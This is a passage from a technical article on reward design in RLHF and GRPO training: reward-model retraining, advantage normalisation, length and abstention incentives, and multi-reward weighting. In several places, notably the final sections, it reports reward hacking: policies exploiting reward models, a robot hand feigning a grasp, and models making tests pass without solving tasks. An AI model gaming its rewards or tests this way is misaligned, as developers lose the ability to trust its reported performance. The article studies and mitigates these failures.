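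The policy also produces the data for its own future reward models. If it gives almost the same answer every time, comparing two of its answers provides very little information. Wolf and colleagues describe an ideal end point where retraining on the optimised policy's answers leaves the reward model unchanged. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to this point if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition. With Wolf and colleagues' β of 0.0001, a change of 0.001 in the difference between two answers' scores would multiply the optimal policy's odds of giving one answer rather than the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

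Retraining a reward model on new data helps only if the labels are sound. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents whose reward model learns from an observed reward that the agent can exploit. Without a filter on the training data, a reward model that kept learning would learn to reward the exploit. Freezing the model avoided this, but in one run the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and the policy's true performance collapsed while its predicted return rose far above any achievable level.

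### Training both models at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) retrained the reward model at every training step. Their reward model takes a maths question, a reference answer and the language model's solution, and scores the solution between 0 and 1. At each step, the language model learns from these scores, and the reward model then learns from new pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

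The pairs are labeled automatically. A rule-based program picks a correct solution from the language model's latest attempts, and an assistant model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions the program accepted were correct, so it is a good source of correct examples. But it also rejected 204 correct solutions, often because of an unusual format. These made up 28% of its rejections, which makes the program less reliable at its other task, checking that the rewritten solutions are wrong.

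The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests for two small language models.

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These are the averages of the five test scores. The paper gives 38.9% for the frozen model with Qwen, which doesn't match its own scores.)

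With the frozen reward model, training rewards jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 as accuracy fell. This collapse happened even though no score could exceed 1. Cooper avoided the collapse, but so did the rule-based program on its own, and Cooper beat that program by only about half a point. Joint training also requires a reliable way to identify correct answers, which doesn't exist for most requests to a chat assistant.

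Video generation has no such program either. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video model that scored higher and higher on a fixed reward model while its image quality declined, and proposes continually retraining the reward model on the video model's current samples. But updating both models does not guarantee that they improve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the policy and its evaluator may settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

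### Training on outdated answers

Developers often save time by running several parts of the training asynchronously, so that none has to wait for the others. Some data are then out of date when they are used. People may compare answers from a policy that has since changed, and the policy may learn from answers that an earlier version wrote.

An algorithm can correct for the second kind of delay by weighting each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This ratio can become extreme in long answers. If each token in a 500-token answer becomes just 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times more likely (1.01⁵⁰⁰). PPO therefore computes the ratio for each token and limits its influence, which makes the updates steadier but less exact. The correction doesn't help with an outdated reward model, because it changes an answer's weight but not its score.

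*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) allows some delay in correcting the reward. A separate language model looks for reward hacking in the answers that training is reinforcing and writes a list of what to penalise. A judge checks new answers against the list. Policy training continues while the list is being revised, and the new version applies from the next batch after it is finished. If a revision took five batches, the policy could keep earning the full reward for a new exploit during that time.

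It is less clear how much harm a given delay does. Christiano and colleagues compared feedback throughout training with feedback only at the beginning, and did not test intermediate delays. Wolf and colleagues always trained for 6,000 steps between reward models, while Hong and colleagues updated theirs at every step. These experiments support retraining, but none shows which interval is best.

### When to retrain or stop

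The reward model's score is a poor guide, as the collapses in the previous section showed. In Hong and colleagues' frozen run, the score looked suspicious when it neared 1, because the other runs stayed around 0.5, but accuracy was already collapsing by then. An unbounded score has no maximum to compare it with.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set can fail to show that the policy is exploiting it. Cooper's reward model stayed at about 89.7% accuracy throughout training, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence of stability. But the frozen reward model scored 89.4% on the same test, and the policy still exploited it. A test containing the current policy's answers would be more useful.

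KL divergence is easy to monitor, and Gao and colleagues' peaks were consistent enough to suggest a limit for a given method and reward model. But developers must first find that limit, and the collapse near 200 in Wolf and colleagues' first round may not occur at the same point with other models or data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that staying close to the original model, as a strict limit requires, also leaves less room for exploration.

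Disagreement among several reward models could show where new judgements are needed. Christiano and colleagues used it to choose clips for comparison, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Wolf and colleagues compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores after giving both the same mean and spread. The mismatch grew at high divergences, including in later rounds where the average scores had moved closer together. This comparison is possible in a simulation, but real training has no gold model.

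The most direct check is to have people compare the current answers with those of the original model. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, just enough to detect a change of 5 points. Wolf and colleagues evaluated their policies every 300 steps, or 20 times per round. Using 400 human comparisons each time would require 8,000 per round, eight times as many as they used to train the first reward model. A developer could check less often but might miss the peak.

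People can also be wrong about what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Asking the same people more often would not have revealed the mistake, and retraining on their answers would have reinforced it.

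## Pass/fail training of reasoning models

For some tasks, a simple program can replace the reward model. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Yang and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with popularising this kind of reward. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which write out many steps before they give an answer. The reward is bounded, and the program doesn't need retraining as the model changes. But the usual training algorithm rescales the reward for every problem, so reward scale still matters. Developers must also choose a default reward for answers that are neither right nor wrong.

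### Eight answers to one problem

The usual algorithm is GRPO, the method without a critic from the experiments with bounded scores. The model writes a group of G answers to the same problem, and the program gives each answer a reward r. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer,

(r − mean)/σ,

where the mean and the standard deviation σ come from the rewards in that group. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

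Suppose one answer out of eight is correct. The mean is 0.125 and σ is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.33. The correct answer gets 0.875/0.33 = +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125/0.33 = −0.38. (Programs that divide by 7 instead of 8 when computing the variance get +2.47 and −0.35.) In general, with k correct answers out of G, a correct one gets √((G − k)/k) and a wrong one gets −√(k/(G − k)).

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | σ | σ² |
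|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If all eight answers get the same reward, every difference from the mean is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that σ also measures how strongly a problem changes the model. The update equals σ times the difference between the average correct answer and the average wrong one. When one of eight answers is correct, it contributes 2.65/8 = 0.33, and the seven wrong ones together contribute −0.33. The multiplier σ is largest when the group is evenly split, even though a lone correct answer has the largest advantage.

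The advantages stay the same if the developer multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to them all. Rewards of 1 and −1, or 100 and 0, would give the same table.

### How a bonus of 0.01 becomes 2.65

This rescaling can greatly enlarge a small extra reward. Suppose the developer adds 0.01 for putting the final answer in a box, so that the program can find it. All eight answers are wrong, and one has a box. The mean is 0.00125 and σ is 0.0033, so the boxed answer gets

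(0.01 − 0.00125)/0.0033 = +2.65,

exactly as if it had been the only correct answer. Adding 0.0001 to σ, as a guard against dividing by zero, would lower this only to 2.57.

If another answer in the group is correct, that answer gets +2.65, the boxed answer gets −0.35 and the rest get −0.38. The bonus has a negligible effect when the group contains both correct and wrong answers, but it has its full effect when the answers are all correct or all wrong.

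Such groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its G answers are all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, this is under 1% if p is 50%, but 66% if p is 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, each of which the language model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal about correctness. With groups of 64, 17% still would give none. If a format bonus varies within these groups, the model learns only from that bonus.

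A bonus for putting the final answer in a box does little harm, because once every answer has a box, they all get the same bonus and it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. A tiny penalty for length causes more trouble, since answers nearly always differ in length. If all eight answers in a group were wrong, GRPO would favour the shorter ones as strongly as if the penalty per token were large, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

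### Removing the divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticise two of GRPO's divisions. The first is the division by σ, which they say gives too much weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. Without it, the multiplier on the update is σ² instead of σ. A group with half its answers correct then counts 2.3 times as much as a group with one correct answer, compared with 1.5 times under GRPO.

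GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length in tokens. When a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, training lowers the probability of each of its tokens with a weight of 1/100 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only 1/1,000 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Researchers had often interpreted longer answers during training as a sign of better reasoning, but Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this division may account for some of the growth. They also found the division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it.

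Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. With GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, without reducing accuracy. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't measure their separate effects.

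Removing a division also changes the size of the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when a group has one correct answer, dropping the division by σ shrinks the advantages nearly threefold in a group of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Dropping the division by length makes the loss roughly 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. Dr. GRPO's code avoids this increase by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum length, but a developer who switches methods may still need a new learning rate.

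Extra weight on hard problems may also be useful. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems, each represented by a single adjustable number. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 99% with division by σ and 88% without it. Some of this difference may come from the larger updates that division by σ produces, because σ is always at least twice σ².

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) goes further than GRPO and deliberately increases the advantage of rare correct answers on hard problems. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) gives a reason for doing so. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, a correct answer is 0.95 better than expected. But a correct answer also raises the mean of its own group, so in groups of eight its average lead over that mean is only 0.83. On a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, a correct answer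 is 0.05 better than expected, but its average lead in groups with at least one wrong answer is 0.145. Dividing by σ changes the size of these errors but doesn't remove them.

### Discarding groups that agree

Another remedy leaves the formula unchanged and replaces the groups that provide no learning signal. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling problems until every group in the batch has at least one correct and one wrong answer. Without this rule, the useful part of each batch shrinks during training, because the model solves more and more problems on every attempt.

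The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on AIME 2024, a maths competition. They added their changes one after another:

| Training method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
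| + discarding groups that agree | 50% |

Discarding groups brought the largest gain, but each gain may depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes. Discarding groups also requires sampling more answers, 3.5 times as many in Bay and Yearick's simulation. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team found that training with this rule still reached the same score sooner, and noted that the longest answers often determine how long sampling takes.

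DAPO's rule depends only on the number of correct answers in a group. It would discard the group of eight wrong answers in which only one is boxed, so normalization would not turn the 0.01 bonus into an advantage of 2.65.

### Normalising each reward separately

Developers often want answers to be short, readable or well formatted as well as correct. If they add up the rewards for these qualities before GRPO normalises them, the reward that varies most within a group has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for unrelated rewards and large groups, a reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training.

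They saw the effect when they trained small language models to translate from English, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. When asked for Japanese, one model learned to raise this score by answering in simple English. In a similar test with Chinese, the share of a model's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% after training with GRPO. Without the division by σ, the share was still 70.7%, because removing it leaves the ratio between the two rewards unchanged.

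Their method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds them up. It reduced the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated MO-GRPO's translations better than those from the original model 71.7% of the time, compared with 33.2% for GRPO's.

Repairing the readability score with a large penalty for text in the wrong language also worked. Only 1.2% of GRPO's outputs were then not in Chinese, and its win rate rose to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. On a third task, where a quality score favoured longer answers and a second score discouraged them, MO-GRPO left both scores close to where they had started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but it could also mean that the model learned little.

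Normalising each reward separately can also give a minor reward too much influence. Suppose one of eight answers is correct but has no box, another is wrong but has a box, and the other six are wrong and have no box. Each of the first two gets 2.65 for one reward and −0.38 for the other, or 2.27 in total. These scores are the same whether the developer set the bonus for the box at 0.01 or at 1. Ichihara and colleagues list equal weighting as a limitation.

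*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the weights after normalising. If the box has a weight of 0.01, the only boxed answer in a group gains 0.026 from it, whether or not the group's answers differ in correctness. GDPO then normalises the totals over the whole batch, which keeps their size steady as developers add more rewards.

They first tested GDPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was learning to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were right, and another, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required format. The table shows averages over five runs.

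| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by σ | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division by σ, the model never learned the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the small size of the format reward is another possible reason. When all the answers in a group had equally good tool calls, dividing by σ gave the format reward full strength. Without the division, the format reward was at most 1, while rewards in other groups differed by up to 6. The model may have learned the format because of the same enlargement that can make a trivial bonus too powerful.

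### When one reward is easier than another

Adjusting the weights may not be enough if one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 more for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. On the main model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 had little effect.

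Under these rewards, a short wrong answer earned 1 point, the same as a long correct one. The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a short wrong answer earned 0, a long correct one 1, and a short correct one 2. The table shows results on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for all answers | 50.2% | 2.1% |
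| GDPO, length reward for all answers | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last method made the model more accurate than it had been before training. More answers went over the limit than with the other methods, but far fewer than before training. Changing the weight of the length reward also had a more predictable effect once that reward depended on correctness.

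### Answers without a grade

Early RLHF often gave a fixed default reward, such as −1, to any answer that lacked the end-of-text token. A learned score has no natural zero, so the effect of this default depends on how complete answers to the same prompt score. An unfinished answer loses 5 points if complete answers score around 4, but gains 2 points if the prompt is difficult and complete answers score around −3, which rewards the model for never finishing. A developer has to compare the default with the scores of ordinary answers, and check it again after replacing the reward model.

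Pass/fail rewards have a fixed zero, but long answers still cause a problem. Developers set a maximum length and usually treat an answer that reaches it as a failure. *DAPO* points out that this can penalise sound reasoning only for its length. The DAPO team's first change was therefore to exclude answers that reach the limit from the update.

But ignoring truncated answers in effect gives them an advantage of 0. A wrong answer has a negative advantage, so a model that is about to fail does better to keep writing until it reaches the limit. The gradual penalty gives it a reason to stop. DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a penalty that rises evenly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens thus gets 0.5, and one of 20,480 gets 0. Even 0 is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer, so the penalty doesn't encourage the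 model to give up early.

When the program can't read a complete answer, it usually marks the answer wrong, as the rule-based checker in the previous section did with 204 correct solutions. To avoid this, the DAPO team rewrote its 17,000 problems to have whole-number answers. For instance, if the solution had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

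A model may also decline to answer. Pass/fail grading gives 0 for this, the same as for a mistake. Suppose the model has a probability c of being right. If it answers, its expected reward is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c,

and if it says "I don't know", it gets 0. Guessing is better whenever c is above 0, even at 1%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the best strategy under such grading is never to abstain.

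To change this, the developer can subtract w points for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected reward of c − (1 − c)w, which is above 0 only if

c > w/(1 + w).

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set w/(1 + w) equal to t and solve for w:

w = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point. For 75% it is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9.

The developer could instead leave wrong answers at 0 and give t points for "I don't know". With t = 0.75, the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer would be 1, 0.75 and 0 instead of 1, 0 and −3. The first set is the second multiplied by 0.25, with 0.75 added. GRPO would compute the same advantages for both, because they depend only on where the reward for abstaining falls between the rewards for wrong and correct answers.

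In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models continue to state falsehoods confidently because of the incentive to guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Part of the problem arises before reinforcement learning, when models learn to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the resulting model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

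Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. If two models are identical except that one always says when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on any test that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks score abstentions, and think adding a few hallucination tests would not be enough.

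### Training a model to abstain

*TruthRL* (2025) applies the idea to training with GRPO. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The model kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions with this scheme, whereas abstentions soon fell to almost zero with ordinary pass/fail rewards.

GRPO can apply the threshold without a direct measure of the model's confidence, because the other answers in the group provide an estimate of it. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive when the group's mean reward is below 0. With a penalty of 1, this happens when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. In a group of eight answers with two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 if the other six answers are wrong, but −0.30 if four are correct and two are wrong. *TruthRL* reports a similar pattern, with abstentions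 becoming rarer in groups that also contained a correct answer.

A higher penalty can make the model give up too soon. Suppose that on a hard problem one answer is correct, one is an abstention and six are wrong:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 50% | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 75% | +2.03 | +1.38 | −0.57 |
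| 9 | 90% | +1.85 | +1.61 | −0.58 |

With a penalty of 9, training reinforces abstaining almost as strongly as answering correctly, and abstaining is much easier to repeat. A model that could have learned to solve the problem may stop attempting it, just as the car, until it could drive safely, earned more by staying parked. The developer could start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves, as Knox and colleagues suggest for collisions.

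### Passing the check without solving the task

A reward between 0 and 1 limits how much an exploit can earn, but training still favors an exploit that earns more than an honest attempt. Suppose a model solves a programming task in one honest attempt out of 50, and a trick makes the tests pass every time. Honest attempts earn 0.02 on average, while the trick earns 1. If one of eight attempts uses the trick and the others fail, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

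Developers often remove the KL penalty from this kind of training as well, as the DAPO team does. Liu, Chen and colleagues also remove it, arguing that a rule-based check, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however much the model's answers change. This argument is good when the program compares two whole numbers, but weaker for software tests, which may cover only part of the task or run where the model's own code can interfere with them. Without the KL penalty, the objective does not discourage strange answers that pass.

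In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in programming environments from its own production training. A model learned to make the tests pass without doing the tasks, and afterwards also behaved worse in other situations. The researchers chose environments with known weaknesses and gave the model information about possible exploits, so the study doesn't measure how often models find such tricks unaided. Earlier that year, OpenAI had described similar tricks by one of its reasoning models. The gap between visible and hidden tests in *SpecBench* and the neglected requests in Yoon and colleagues' experiments suggest the problem persisted in 2026.

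A second check can make a trick unprofitable if it catches the trick often enough. Suppose it does so with probability d, and the model then loses w points. The trick's expected reward is

(1 − d) − dw.

If honest attempts earn 0.02 points and the check detects the trick 20% of the time, the penalty has to be above 3.9 points. If the check detects it 90% of the time, 0.1 points is enough. If the check never detects the trick, no penalty has any effect.
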